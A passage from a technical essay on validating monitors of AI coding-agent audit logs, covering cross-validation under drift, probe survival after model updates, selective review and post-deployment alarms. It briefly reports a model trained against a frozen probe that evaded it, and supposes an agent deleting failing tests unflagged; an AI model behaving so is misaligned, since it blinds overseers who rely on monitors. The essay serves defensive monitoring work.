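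Roth is also the study's only author, used language models as principal tools for the analysis and the writing, and has not yet published the raw results. The experiment has no separate later period either, so it measures how much the order of the records changes the score, but not whether forward-chaining comes closer to future error. I would treat 0.023 as a rough sign that the effect can be small on public datasets. Roth warns that it could be substantially larger in working systems.

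### When the choice of model is at stake

Mozetič and colleagues used only one kind of classifier, and Cerqueira and colleagues based their reported rankings on one kind of model. Their results therefore concern how accurately a method estimates error, and provide little evidence about which method would choose the best of several rules. A comparison of five kinds of model on power-grid data gives a partial answer.

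Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, trained models to distinguish normal operation from five kinds of attack. Their data had 1,529 half-second windows, with features from network traffic and electrical measurements. They scored every model by F1 averaged over the six classes, first with five shuffled folds and then with a rolling test. In the rolling test, they trained on the data before each of eight cut-offs and tested on the data just after it.

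| Model | Shuffled | Rolling | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Neural network, current window only | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| Neural network, current and four earlier windows | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.07 |

Shuffling raised scores most for the network with earlier windows. Hoque and colleagues explain that it could recognise near-copies of the test windows in its training data. This network scored best on the shuffled folds, while gradient boosting scored best in the rolling test. But the two differ by only 0.02 in the rolling test, and the random forest's score had a standard deviation of 0.06 across cut-offs. So although shuffling inflated every model's score, choosing a model by those scores would have done little harm here.

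The researchers also tested the random forest with blocked folds, which gave 0.93, and with a single test on the last quarter of each class's data, which gave 0.80. They attribute the first drop to neighbouring windows and the larger remaining fall to drift. They did not run a control with matched training-set sizes, and the rolling test's first cut-off left half of the data for training, compared with 80% in the shuffled folds. However, smaller training sets can't explain the whole fall, because scores generally declined at later cut-offs, where the models had more training data.

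The dataset has a more serious problem that no split can fix. Hoque and colleagues note that each class comes from a separate recording, so a model can identify the recording instead of the attack. The company whose violations and harmless sessions came from different months had a similar problem. Each recording also lasted only minutes, which is too short to measure how quickly a detector becomes outdated over a year.

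Even a sound time-ordered test may not show that a complicated rule is worthwhile. In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) studied records of which programs started, which files they opened and which connections they made. Of the data in these studies, these records are the most like a coding agent's log. The team kept the final period for testing and used only earlier data to choose model versions and alert thresholds. They cite earlier work for the claim that random splits hide drift and don't compare random and time-ordered splits themselves.

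The researchers tested four learned detectors against a simple allowlist, which flags any program whose name or location did not appear in the training data. The allowlist had the highest F1 on all four main datasets. On three of them, no learned detector's F1 exceeded 0.01. On the fourth, the allowlist scored 0.27 and the best learned detector 0.25. That detector could reach 0.62 with a lower threshold, but the researchers learned this from the test period, too late for a real monitor to use it.

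Shuffling would probably make an allowlist like this look worse than it is. If an attack's records were spread over all the folds, the attack's programs would appear in the training data, and the allowlist would treat them as familiar. Leakage between records of the same incident can therefore improve the measured performance of a rule that learns what violations look like, but reduce that of a rule that learns what is normal.

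### How far the results apply to AI audit logs

In both studies with a separate later period, cross-validation tended to underestimate the later error and past-to-future testing tended to overestimate it. Both also found blocked folds better than random folds when the data may drift. Past-to-future testing had no significant advantage over blocked folds in the study of tweets, but in the other study holdouts did better than blocked folds on drifting series. One possible reason for the difference is the length of the later period. The later tweets came immediately after the training data and were often far fewer, while the last 30% of a series allows more time for change.

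A log whose AI system changes during the year resembles the drifting series more than the stationary ones. The evidence therefore favours time-ordered tests over random folds for such a log, but it is much weaker on whether they are also better than blocked folds.

None of these studies reproduces the 14-day wait for verdicts. Cerqueira and colleagues assume that each value is available to the model immediately, and Mozetič and colleagues ignored when the human labels would have become available. Labels from the future caused most of the inflation in the malware experiment by Miller and colleagues. A past-to-future test that ignores verdict dates could therefore underestimate error in an audit log, even though it overestimated error on tweets.

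Violations are also much rarer than the classes in the tweet study, where 26% of the labels were negative. With 2% violations, chance differences between test periods matter more, and a method that tests all 240 violations has an advantage that would hardly show in the tweet data. Mozetič and colleagues left no gap between training and test data and ignored retweets and replies, which resemble the repeated sessions of one team. A blocked test with a gap might therefore have done better than theirs.

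Guerra and colleagues describe another problem that audit logs may share. Their labels identify programs that took part in an attack, but not always when the malicious behavior began. When such a program had been active earlier, they kept it in the training data, because removing it would have used knowledge from the test period and made the program look new when the attack came. A company that learns in month 11 that an account was compromised should likewise keep the account's earlier sessions in the training sets for earlier cut-offs, with the verdicts they had at the time.

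### Running the test on one's own log

The company can run the same test on its log, for example by treating day 300 as the present and months 11 and 12 as the future. By day 300, it had final verdicts on the sessions from days 1 to 286.

1. Set aside months 11 and 12, and use only what the company knew on day 300.
2. Estimate the tree's catch rate and average loss with ten random folds, with blocked folds and 21-day gaps, and with the replay.
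3. Add the size-matched control for the replay.
4. Fit the tree to all 9,533 early sessions and apply it to months 11 and 12. If the company refits its rule every month, it should also refit the tree at the end of month 11.
5. Compare each estimate with the actual result, and record both the sign and the size of the difference.

The replay now has cut-offs at days 120, 180 and 240, and its last test ends on day 286. The margins below are for a tree that catches 75% of violations in the long run.

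| Result | Sessions tested | Violations tested | 95% margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten random folds | 9,533 | 191 | ±6 points |
| Blocked folds | 9,533 | 191 | ±6 points |
| Replay | 5,533 | 111 | ±8 points |
| Months 11 and 12 | 2,000 | 40 | ±13 points |

The catch rate observed in the later months is thus the least precise number in the comparison. Suppose random folds estimate a catch rate of 80%, the replay estimates 70%, and the tree's long-run rate in those months is 72%. The replay's estimate is closer, but with 40 violations there is a 28% chance that the observed rate will be above 75%, which would make random folds look more accurate.

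Repeating the test with day 180 and day 240 as the present, each followed by a two-month future, raises the number of later violations to 120. The early part is then much shorter, and with day 180 as the present, the replay has only 31 violations to test on. A company that monitors several AI agents can learn more by running the test once on each agent's log and counting each log as one result, as Mozetič and colleagues did with languages. Trying many trees on the same log helps less, because they are all tested on the same 40 later violations.

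The company should also test a simple rule, such as one that flags any session with a command absent from the training data. If the tree can't beat that rule in months 11 and 12, finding better features matters more than the choice of split. Once the company has looked at those two months, it can't use them as unseen data to report the performance of a rule it chooses afterwards.

If the size-matched control and the replay give similar scores, the order of the records probably matters little in this log, and the company can trust the folds that test every violation more. If the replay's score is much lower, the company should examine the cut-offs one at a time and report the results for days 120 and 240, which fall just before a model change, separately from the result for day 180.

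## When the monitored AI system is replaced

When a company replaces its agent, dates become a poor guide to which records are alike. In the invented log, the model changes between days 120 and 121, so a session from day 121 comes from the same model as one from day 240 but a different model from one the day before.

Many studies of drift look at slower change. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, trained models on school portraits from 1905 to 2013, on product reviews and on scientific abstracts, each time using all the data up to a cutoff date. The models performed worse on periods further past the cutoff. Hairstyles and vocabulary change a little every year, so elapsed time is a sensible measure of drift in such data. In the log, the number of replacements between two sessions probably matters more than the number of days.

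Giving recent records more weight therefore doesn't help just after a replacement. On day 130, the newest final verdict concerns a session from day 116, when the first model was still running. The first final verdict on the second model arrives on day 135.

### Holding out a whole version

Each version of the agent fills two of the six blocks, so every blocked fold trains on some sessions from the version it tests. To learn how well a rule would work on an unfamiliar model, the company has to hold out all of a version's sessions at once.

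| Method | Training sessions from the tested version | Violations tested | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked folds | 1,300 in every fold | 240 | How well will the rule work if the current model stays? |
| Forward-chaining | None in two tests, 1,533 in the other two | 160 | How well would last year's routine have worked? |
| Whole version held out | None | 240 | How well will the rule work on a new model? |

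With 21-day gaps, holding out the first or third version leaves 7,300 training sessions, and holding out the second leaves 6,600. These training sets are smaller than those of the blocked folds, which may explain part of any drop in the score.

The forward-chaining average can hide the difference between new and familiar models. Suppose the tree catches 62% of violations in the tests that start at days 120 and 240, when the model is new, and 78% in those that start at days 180 and 300, when it is familiar. The average is 70%, but the rate over the next year may be different. If the company refits the tree every month, the tree lacks records of the current model in only one month out of four. If it catches 62% of violations in that month and 78% in the other three, the yearly rate would be 74%.

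Holding out versions has two weaknesses. When the company tests on the second model, the training data include the third, which may have inherited some of the second's habits. The log also contains only three versions. If the tree caught 80%, 75% and 55% of their violations, a standard 95% prediction interval for a fourth version would run from 4% to above 100%. The 240 violations are enough to estimate fairly precisely how well the tree did on these three models, but they are little help in predicting how well it will do on the next one.

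### Frozen probes on updated models

Researchers can create many more model changes than one company experiences in a year. Duan (2026) did this in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* for linear probes, which depend on the model more directly than a tree does because they read its internal activations. The four tasks were detecting harmful requests, high-stakes requests, personal data, and requests that a model should refuse.

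Duan trained them on two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, froze them, and scored the same test prompts before and after each of 12 updates. Five updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. The other seven used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices. Three of these added separate matrices, three merged the same matrices into the model's weights, and one (QLoRA) fine-tuned a quantized model.

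Each probe was tested at six layers and with five random training samples, for a planned total of 2,880 combinations, or cells. Three kinds of quantized Gemma model were unavailable, which left 2,520 cells.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantization, INT8 or NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.46% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.33% | 0% |
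| Quantization, weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.83% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.33% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.19% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The contrast is large, but the percentages are less certain than they would be if the 1,680 fine-tuning cells were independent. Those cells come from only eight separately trained sets of LoRA matrices, four for each model, and the merged versions failed in almost exactly the same cells as the separate ones.

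The drop in performance also depended on the task. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cells for personal data, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes requests and 8% for requests to refuse. Even a small drop in AUROC can matter when violations are rare. For high-stakes requests, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the median share of cases caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 12 percentage points.

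Duan then tried to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before testing the updated model, such as the type of update and the probe's original accuracy. Duan held out whole groups of cells, much as the company would hold out a version. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in AUROC.

| Held out | Best lookup of past averages | Best learned predictor |
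| --- | --- | --- |
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| One monitoring task | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The learned predictor beat the averages by the 0.05 that Duan had required in advance, except when a whole model was held out. The study had only two models, so in that case the predictor had to learn from one and predict for the other. The predictions are good enough to decide which probes to check first, but the probes still need to be checked.

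Fine-tuning had mostly moved the information that the probes used rather than destroying it. In a check of 42 cells, probes retrained on the updated model regained a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also found that the old probe could be repaired without labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the mapped activations.

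Of 216 cells, 105 needed no repair, and this method repaired the other 111. A cell counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC, which is a lenient criterion, but the typical recovery was nearly complete. Probes for personal data started with an AUROC of 0.855, lost 0.13 to 0.15, and recovered to between 0.853 and 0.861. A company can use this repair only if it can read the activations of both models. The map also gives a probe no information about kinds of violation that the old model never committed.

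Duan applied each of these updates separately to a small model and kept the prompts fixed, which isolates the effect of the update. When a system is replaced in deployment, the developer may change the whole architecture, and customers may start giving the agent different work.

### Conflicting results on the same prompts

Two other studies used XSTest, the set of safe and unsafe prompts from Duan's most stable task. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them to two successors of each. One successor was trained on a stronger model's reasoning, and the other was the developer's chat version. The probes worked about as well on the successors, with AUROC changing by between −0.011 and +0.027.

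In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) found larger losses. After they fine-tuned two Qwen models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals, ordinary probes lost between 0.048 and 0.098. The studies differ in both how they built the probes and how they changed the models, so it isn't clear which difference explains the results. A company can't safely assume from any of these studies that its own probe will still work after an update.

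A stable AUROC also doesn't guarantee stable alerts. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, but the same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts from another source.

Bakker and Louizos also held out entire models, testing on each of six in turn. They described each text by its distances, inside the model, to a fixed set of reference texts, which lets a probe trained on one model work on another of a different size. For unsafe completions in one dataset, AUROC was 0.949 when the probe was tested on its own model and 0.864 when it was tested on an unseen one. On a set of trivia questions, it fell from 0.891 to about 0.73. Six models support a better estimate than the log's three versions, but the result still varied widely by task.

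### A benchmark with changing agents

Replacement doesn't always do much harm. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) wanted to save money by running new agents on only some of a benchmark's tasks. One of the benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0, had 50 agents at its launch in October 2025 and gained 51 more over the next three and a half months. The new agents used 17 kinds of scaffold (the software that manages a model's tools, memory and retries) that none of the original agents had used.

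In an expanding-window test, Ndzomga chose tasks using only the agents submitted so far, then predicted the next agent's score on the full benchmark. Across eight benchmarks, the best method for each had an average rank correlation of 0.90 with the true order of the agents, compared with 0.95 when the choice of tasks could use all the other agents, including later ones. Using only earlier agents had a larger effect on the score predictions, reducing the share of variance they explained from 0.90 to 0.71.

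So the changing population barely affected the ranking of agents, although it did affect estimates of how good they were. This resembles the difference between choosing a tree and estimating its error. But Ndzomga's problem was easier than the company's in two ways. Ndzomga had each new agent's results on the selected tasks, whereas the company has no final verdicts on a new model for 14 days. The selected tasks also counted towards the full score, so some agreement between the two was inevitable. Ndzomga warns that a large jump in capability could quickly make the selected tasks useless.

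### Verdicts only on flagged sessions

Like the replay, all these tests need verdicts on unflagged sessions, but reviewers may judge only the flagged ones. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on checking AI-assigned labels, describes reviewing only flagged cases as common practice and points out that it overlooks missed cases.

The tree from the earlier loss calculation flags 75 of a month's 1,000 sessions and catches 15 of the 20 violations. Reviewers who see only the flagged sessions find only those 15, so the tree's catch rate appears to be 100% when it is really 75%.

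Replacing the model makes this problem worse. If the second model deletes failing tests and the old tree doesn't flag that, no reviewer sees those sessions. The next tree then has no examples of this behavior to learn from, and the company has no reason to suspect a new kind of violation from the log.

Having verdicts only for selected sessions also distorts the choice between trees. A better tree may flag the five missed violations, but those flags count as false alarms if the company treats unreviewed sessions as harmless. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives an example in which averaging only the audited cases favours the worse of two options, and collecting more data doesn't correct the mistake.

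The remedy is to review a random sample of unflagged sessions and weight each reviewed session by the inverse of its chance of review. If session i has a chance πᵢ of review and a loss Lᵢ, the average loss over all N sessions is estimated by

(1/N) Σ Lᵢ/πᵢ

where the sum runs over reviewed sessions only. Suppose reviewers judge every flagged session and a random 20% of the rest, which adds 185 reviews a month.

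| Sessions | Number | Violations | Chance of review | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 75 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Not flagged | 925 | 5 | 0.2 | 5 |

On average, the sample contains one of the five missed violations, which then counts as five. With the earlier penalties, the estimated loss is (5 + 60 × 0.05)/1,000 = 0.008, which matches the tree's true average loss. Reviewing only flagged sessions and assuming the rest were harmless would give 0.003.

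The estimate for a single month is very noisy, because the sample may easily contain zero or two missed violations. Over a year at the same rates, the tree catches 180 violations and misses 60, and the sample includes about 12 of those misses. The estimated number of misses then has a 95% margin of about plus or minus 30, so the estimated catch rate could range from 67% to 86%.

Companies can review suspicious sessions more often, as long as every session has a known chance of review above zero. A very small chance of review gives a session a very large weight, so *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) divides by the sum of the weights instead of N in its experiments. This makes the estimate slightly biased but less variable.

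Weighting is less reliable when the company has to guess afterwards how likely each session was to be reviewed. For example, reviewers may have opened some sessions because a customer telephoned, but the log doesn't record the call. In a medical simulation with a similar hidden influence, *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) found that weights based on the recorded inputs made no difference to the results, while weights that included the hidden influence improved them substantially. A random sample avoids this problem because the company sets the chances of review itself.

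### Responses to the rule

People may change their behaviour once they know about a rule. If Team 14 learns that many failed commands trigger an alert, it can spread the same work over several accounts. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists users adapting to earlier responses as one reason the usual statistical assumptions fail for deployed language models.

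Developers can also change the agent in response to alerts, for example by training it not to trigger them. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that a model trained against a frozen probe evaded it by shifting its activations across the probe's boundary. When the researchers kept refitting the probe during training, the harmful signal remained detectable. This supports refitting a rule after each round of training, but a refitted rule may still miss the signal.

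No split of the old log can measure such responses, even if the replay is perfect, because the company collected the records before any team had received the tree's alerts.

Acting on an alert can also change the verdict. If the monitor stops a session before the agent publishes a password, no violation occurs and reviewers may call the session harmless. The next tree learns to classify such sessions as harmless. The company should record which rule was active, whether it flagged the session and what happened next. It could give stopped sessions a separate verdict on whether the agent was about to break policy. It could also let a small random share of sessions flagged for minor violations continue, so that reviewers can see how they end.

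### Checks after deployment

Because past records can't settle these questions, the company has to keep measuring the rule's error after it starts using it. Human verdicts are expensive, so Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few of them with many labels from a second model. In its simplest form, their estimate of the current loss is

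A + (B − C)

where A is the average loss on unreviewed sessions according to the second model, B is the average loss on reviewed sessions according to humans, and C is the average loss on those same reviewed sessions according to the second model. If A is 0.006, B is 0.010 and C is 0.007, the estimate is 0.009. The difference between B and C corrects the second model's bias, so a poor second model makes the estimate noisier but doesn't push it systematically up or down.

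The method averages these estimates since monitoring began and computes a lower confidence bound on the average. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the original loss plus a tolerance that the company chooses. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a preset limit, however long monitoring lasts.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a language model that answered questions, with 1 human-labelled question and 15 unlabelled questions at each step. From step 200, they added questions that the model couldn't answer. Its average loss crossed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with about step 530 using human labels alone, so the second model shortened the delay modestly, from about 250 steps to about 220. A more capable second model shortened it further.

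The log doesn't meet several of this test's conditions. The human labels arrived immediately, while the company waits 14 days for its own. The guarantee also requires independent records at each step, but Team 14's sessions are linked. The reviewed sessions have to be a random sample, so using verdicts on flagged sessions alone would invalidate the correction.

The long average is also slow to reflect a change in loss after a replacement. If the tree's loss doubles on day 241, its average since day 1 is only 11% higher by day 270. The company should therefore restart the average whenever it replaces the agent, although each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

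To catch unannounced changes, such as an update by an outside provider, the company can also track daily figures that need no verdict, such as the share of sessions flagged. A sudden change in that share is a reason to review more sessions, though it doesn't show whether the tree has become worse. Xie suggests that after such a break, an organisation may need to suspend its old statistical guarantees and rebuild them on new data.

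The company knows the date of a planned replacement, so it doesn't need an alarm. It could raise the chance of review for unflagged sessions from 20% to 50% for the first month, which would add about 280 reviews. If the tree misses 10 of the new model's violations that month, reviewers would find about five of them instead of two.

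## Choosing the complexity of a rule and its alert threshold

The company still has to decide how detailed its tree can be and how suspicious a session must look before the tree raises an alert. Both choices depend on validation scores, which depend on how the company splits its log.

### Settings that limit detail

A *complexity parameter* is a setting that limits how detailed a rule may become. For a decision tree, it is usually a price per leaf. The analyst grows a large tree and then prunes it to minimise

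R(T) + α|T|

where R(T) is the training loss of tree T, |T| is its number of leaves and α is the price of a leaf. At each step, the program removes the branch that adds the least training loss per leaf removed. This produces a series of ever smaller trees, and each value of α selects one of them. Suppose pruning the company's tree gives these training losses:

| Leaves | Training loss per 1,000 sessions | Total at α = 0.4 | Total at α = 0.2 |
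| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 13.6 | 14.4 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 10.8 | 12.4 | 11.6 |
| 8 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 10.0 |
| 16 | 6.4 | 12.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 11.2 |

Any α between 0.25 and 0.6 selects 8 leaves, and a lower price selects more.

For a linear probe, the usual choice is the lasso, which penalises the size of the weights. With squared error it minimises

(1/2n) Σ (yᵢ − β·xᵢ)² + λ Σ |βⱼ|

If the features are uncorrelated and on a common scale, the lasso penalty moves every least-squares weight towards zero by λ and sets any weight smaller than λ in absolute value to exactly zero. With λ = 0.05, weights of 0.50, 0.12 and −0.03 become 0.45, 0.07 and 0. Otto and colleagues list uncorrelated observations among the conditions under which the lasso reliably finds the right features, and note that it can fail when the features are correlated. In an audit log, both the observations and the features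 are likely to be correlated.

Capping the number of rules and the number of conditions in each limits the complexity of a rule list. The number of candidate rules searched matters too. Chen and colleagues built a pool of 5,356 conditions for their coding agent, which gives about 14.3 million possible pairs, so some two-condition rules will fit 180 runs well by chance.

### Two splits, two trees

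The company now validates all five trees with both ten random folds and the four-block replay. A tree that never flags anything would have a loss of 20 per 1,000 sessions.

| Leaves | Random folds | Forward-chaining | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 14.0 | 15.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 11.5 | 13.1 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 9.8 | 12.4 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 8.6 | 12.9 | 4.3 |
| 32 | 7.9 | 14.2 | 6.3 |

The company would choose 32 leaves if it used random folds and 8 if it used forward-chaining. If the forward-chaining losses are right, choosing 32 leaves instead of 8 raises the loss per 1,000 sessions by 1.8, to 14.2, while the company expects a loss of 7.9.

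Part of the widening difference arises because a held-out verdict's noise covaries with the rule's prediction. In a tree with L leaves of equal size, each of the n training records has a weight of L/n in its leaf. If a test record has c near-copies in the training data, and the noise in each has correlation ρ with the test record's noise, the test record's squared error is too low by 2cρL/n times the noise variance. Near-copies have almost the same features, so they stay in the test record's leaf while further splits remove unrelated records. Doubling the number of leaves then doubles the underestimate.

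The correction that Rabinowicz and Rosset derive depends on the same weights, so each candidate needs its own.

### Smoothing under correlated errors

Statisticians know this problem best from smoothing, where the complexity parameter controls how closely a curve follows the data. *On Neighbourhood Cross Validation* (Wood, 2024) gives an example in which a series has a constant mean, and each day's error is the sum of that day's random shock and the shocks of the day before and the day after. The analyst estimates each day's mean by averaging nearby values. The widest possible average is best because the true mean never changes, but leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one value at a time, selects the narrowest.

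In units of the variance of one shock, the leave-one-out error is 1 for the average of the two adjacent values and about 3 for a very wide average. For an independent new value with the same mean, the errors are 5 and about 3, so the wide average is better. Dropping two days on each side of the held-out value removes all the shared shocks, and cross-validation then ranks the two averages correctly.

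Neighbourhood cross-validation applies this remedy generally, by leaving out each record's neighbours when predicting it, as h-block does. Wood approximates the refit for each record with a single step from the full fit, so tuning takes about as much computation as fitting. The approximation works for models with smooth losses and squared penalties, which include many linear probes but not trees or the lasso.

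Wood tested the method on a wavy curve with errors that had a correlation of 0.6 from one point to the next. These are averages over 500 simulated series:

| Method | Squared error, 250 points | Squared error, 1,000 points | Coverage of 95% intervals, 1,000 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave out four neighbours on each side | 0.085 | 0.024 | 0.943 |
| Model the correlation explicitly | 0.297 | 0.022 | 0.965 |
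| Likelihood method that ignores correlation | 0.159 | 0.046 | 0.695 |
| Approximate leave-one-out | 0.241 | 0.072 | 0.666 |

The explicit model was the correct one here, and it still did much worse on the shorter series.

He also predicted the early-morning load on the British electricity grid. A standard fit and a neighbourhood fit both had an average error of 1.1% on the data up to 2015. On 2016 data, the standard fit's error rose to 3.0% and the neighbourhood fit's to 1.6%. The nominal 95% prediction intervals contained 65% of the new values for the standard fit and 91% for the neighbourhood fit. The standard fit used a likelihood method instead of shuffled folds, so this is evidence about ignoring correlation in general.

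Wood then tried a forecasting version that dropped all data after the start of each test week, and its errors were practically the same. David Miller (2024), in *Neighbourhood cross-validation for time series*, found similar agreement on 365 daily measurements of soil moisture. He measured complexity in effective degrees of freedom, roughly the number of free parameters a curve uses. An ordinary fit used 14.9, a fit that left out 20 days on each side used 3.4, and one that predicted each month from earlier months used 4.0. He didn't test the curves on a later year, but both examples suggest that blocked and forward-chaining validation can lead to similar complexity when the series doesn't change abruptly.

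### When a biased score still picks the right tree

Defenders of random folds can reply that choosing a tree requires only the right ranking. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, prove a simple result that supports them. When an analyst picks the better-scoring of two models, the extra loss from a wrong choice is at most

|estimated difference in loss − true difference in loss|

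An error shared by both models cancels out, and in the power-grid comparison shuffling did little harm to the choice.

The reply depends on the bias being nearly equal, which is more plausible for two trees of similar size than for a tree and a linear probe. Roth measured how unequal it can be by copying test rows into the training data. Copying 5% of the rows raised an unrestricted decision tree's AUROC by 0.011 more than a logistic regression's, and copying 30% raised it by 0.064 more. Sessions from the same team are only near-copies, so the effect in the log should be smaller, but it would still favour the more detailed rule.

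Forward-chaining has the opposite bias and favors simpler trees, because its small early training sets hurt detailed trees most. Eight leaves may therefore be slightly too few for the final tree. The company can check this by running Roth's size-matched control separately for each number of leaves.

### The one-standard-error rule

The difference of 0.5 between 8 and 16 leaves could easily be luck. A common way to allow for this is to choose the simplest rule whose loss is within one standard error of the lowest. *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022) traces the idea to Breiman and colleagues in 1984, who reported that it made the choice of regression trees more stable.

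For the 8-leaf tree, the losses in the four test blocks were 14.5, 11.0, 13.5 and 10.6. Their standard deviation is 1.90, and dividing by √4 gives a standard error of 0.95. Adding this to the mean loss of 12.4 gives a cut-off of 13.35. The 4-leaf tree, at 13.1, is below the cut-off and the 2-leaf tree, at 15.0, is above it, so the rule selects 4 leaves.

Four blocks are too few for this to be reliable. Even if the losses were independent and normally distributed, an estimate of 0.95 would be compatible with a true standard error anywhere from about 0.54 to 3.5. At 0.54 the rule would keep 8 leaves, and at 3.5 it would select 2. In fact, the losses aren't independent, because later training sets contain the earlier ones. The two highest losses come from the blocks that begin with a new model, so part of the standard error may reflect the replacement schedule.

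A more basic flaw is that the rule ignores the correlation between the trees' losses. *Resonance Statistics -Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026), a paper on fitting nuclear data, makes this criticism. The candidates share the same data, so their errors are correlated. The original rule left out many real resonances (peaks in how strongly nuclei react with neutrons), while a version that accounted for this correlation recovered close to the right number.

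The company can allow for it by comparing the two trees block by block:

| Test months | 4 leaves | 8 leaves | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 and 6 | 15.0 | 14.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 and 8 | 12.1 | 11.0 | 1.1 |
| 9 and 10 | 13.9 | 13.5 | 0.4 |
| 11 and 12 | 11.4 | 10.6 | 0.8 |
| Average | 13.1 | 12.4 | 0.7 |

Both trees have higher losses on the hard blocks, so the differences between them vary much less than the losses themselves. The average difference is more than four times its standard error of 0.16. The smaller tree is worse in every block, so on these figures the company should keep 8 leaves.

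Tests of the original rule in other fields give mixed results. In *Lasso tuning through the flexible-weighted bootstrap* (2019), the rule selected models half the size of those with the lowest error. *The L-test* (2025) found that the lowest-error choice did better in every setting tested, although it measured the power of a hypothesis test rather than prediction. *Local Epochs, Averaging, and Variable Selection in Federated Lasso* (2026) tested the rule on data divided among several sites. In the baseline case, the rule raised one method's F1 for finding the true variables from 0.27 to 0.50 but also somewhat increased prediction error. When the signal was weak, the rule lowered F1 by 0.26, and 98% of the selected models contained no variables.

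The weak-signal result should concern the company because violations are rare, and the equivalent of an empty model is a tree that never raises an alert. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) adds that no principle fixes the cut-off at one standard error. A conventional 5% test would put it at about 1.6 standard errors. The one-standard-error rule is a reasonable tie-break when reviewers value a tree they can read, but it doesn't show that the simpler tree will predict better.

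### How much a score can tell

A two-month block contains 40 violations. If a tree has a long-run catch rate (recall) of 0.8, the standard error of its measured recall is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 40) ≈ 0.06

if the violations are independent. If they come in incidents of c violations each, and outcomes within an incident have correlation ρ, then m violations carry as much information as

m / (1 + (c − 1)ρ)

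independent ones. Eight incidents of five violations with ρ = 0.5 are worth about 13, and the standard error rises to 0.11. If the tree always catches either all or none of an incident, the 40 violations are worth only eight.

The same scarcity affects the loss. Suppose the 8-leaf tree misses 8 violations per 1,000 sessions and raises 88 false alarms, for a loss of 8 + 88 × 0.05 = 12.4. Chance alone would then give the two-month losses a standard deviation of about 1.6, mostly from the missed violations, compared with the observed 1.9. Either chance or the replacement schedule could explain most of the spread, and four blocks are too few to tell which.

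Resampling whole stretches of time keeps related sessions together:

1. Cut the 240 days that the replay tested into eight stretches of 30 days, which is longer than the 21 days over which sessions can share events.
2. Draw eight stretches at random, allowing repeats.
3. Compute both trees' average losses on the drawn sessions from their stored flags, and take the difference.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

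Eight stretches still give only a rough range. The stored flags also stay fixed, so the range leaves out how much the trees might have differed if the company had trained them on another year. Refitting on resampled records isn't an easy way to include this variation. When Roth repeated the whole cross-validation on resampled datasets, the 95% intervals for decision trees contained the reference value only 22% of the time.

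Ordinary cross-validation intervals also did badly. Roth set aside half of each dataset, ran five-fold cross-validation on the other half, and checked whether a nominal 95% interval contained the AUROC on the held-out half. The last column shows the same formulas applied to the 8-leaf tree's four blocks.

| Interval | Measured coverage | 8-leaf tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard error × 1.96 | 55% | 10.5 to 14.3 |
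| Standard error × t value | 70% | 9.4 to 15.4 |
| Standard deviation of folds × 1.96 | 87% | 8.7 to 16.1 |

The standard formula treats the folds as independent, although they share most of their training data. But the 55% probably exaggerates the problem, because the reference AUROC has sampling error too. If both halves are equally noisy, even an interval of the correct width would contain the reference value only about 83% of the time. Roth treated the rows in the datasets as independent, so these figures don't include the additional error from related sessions. Baygin and colleagues caution more generally that the spread of fold scores describes differences between folds and isn't automatically a measure of uncertainty.

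### The price of picking the best score

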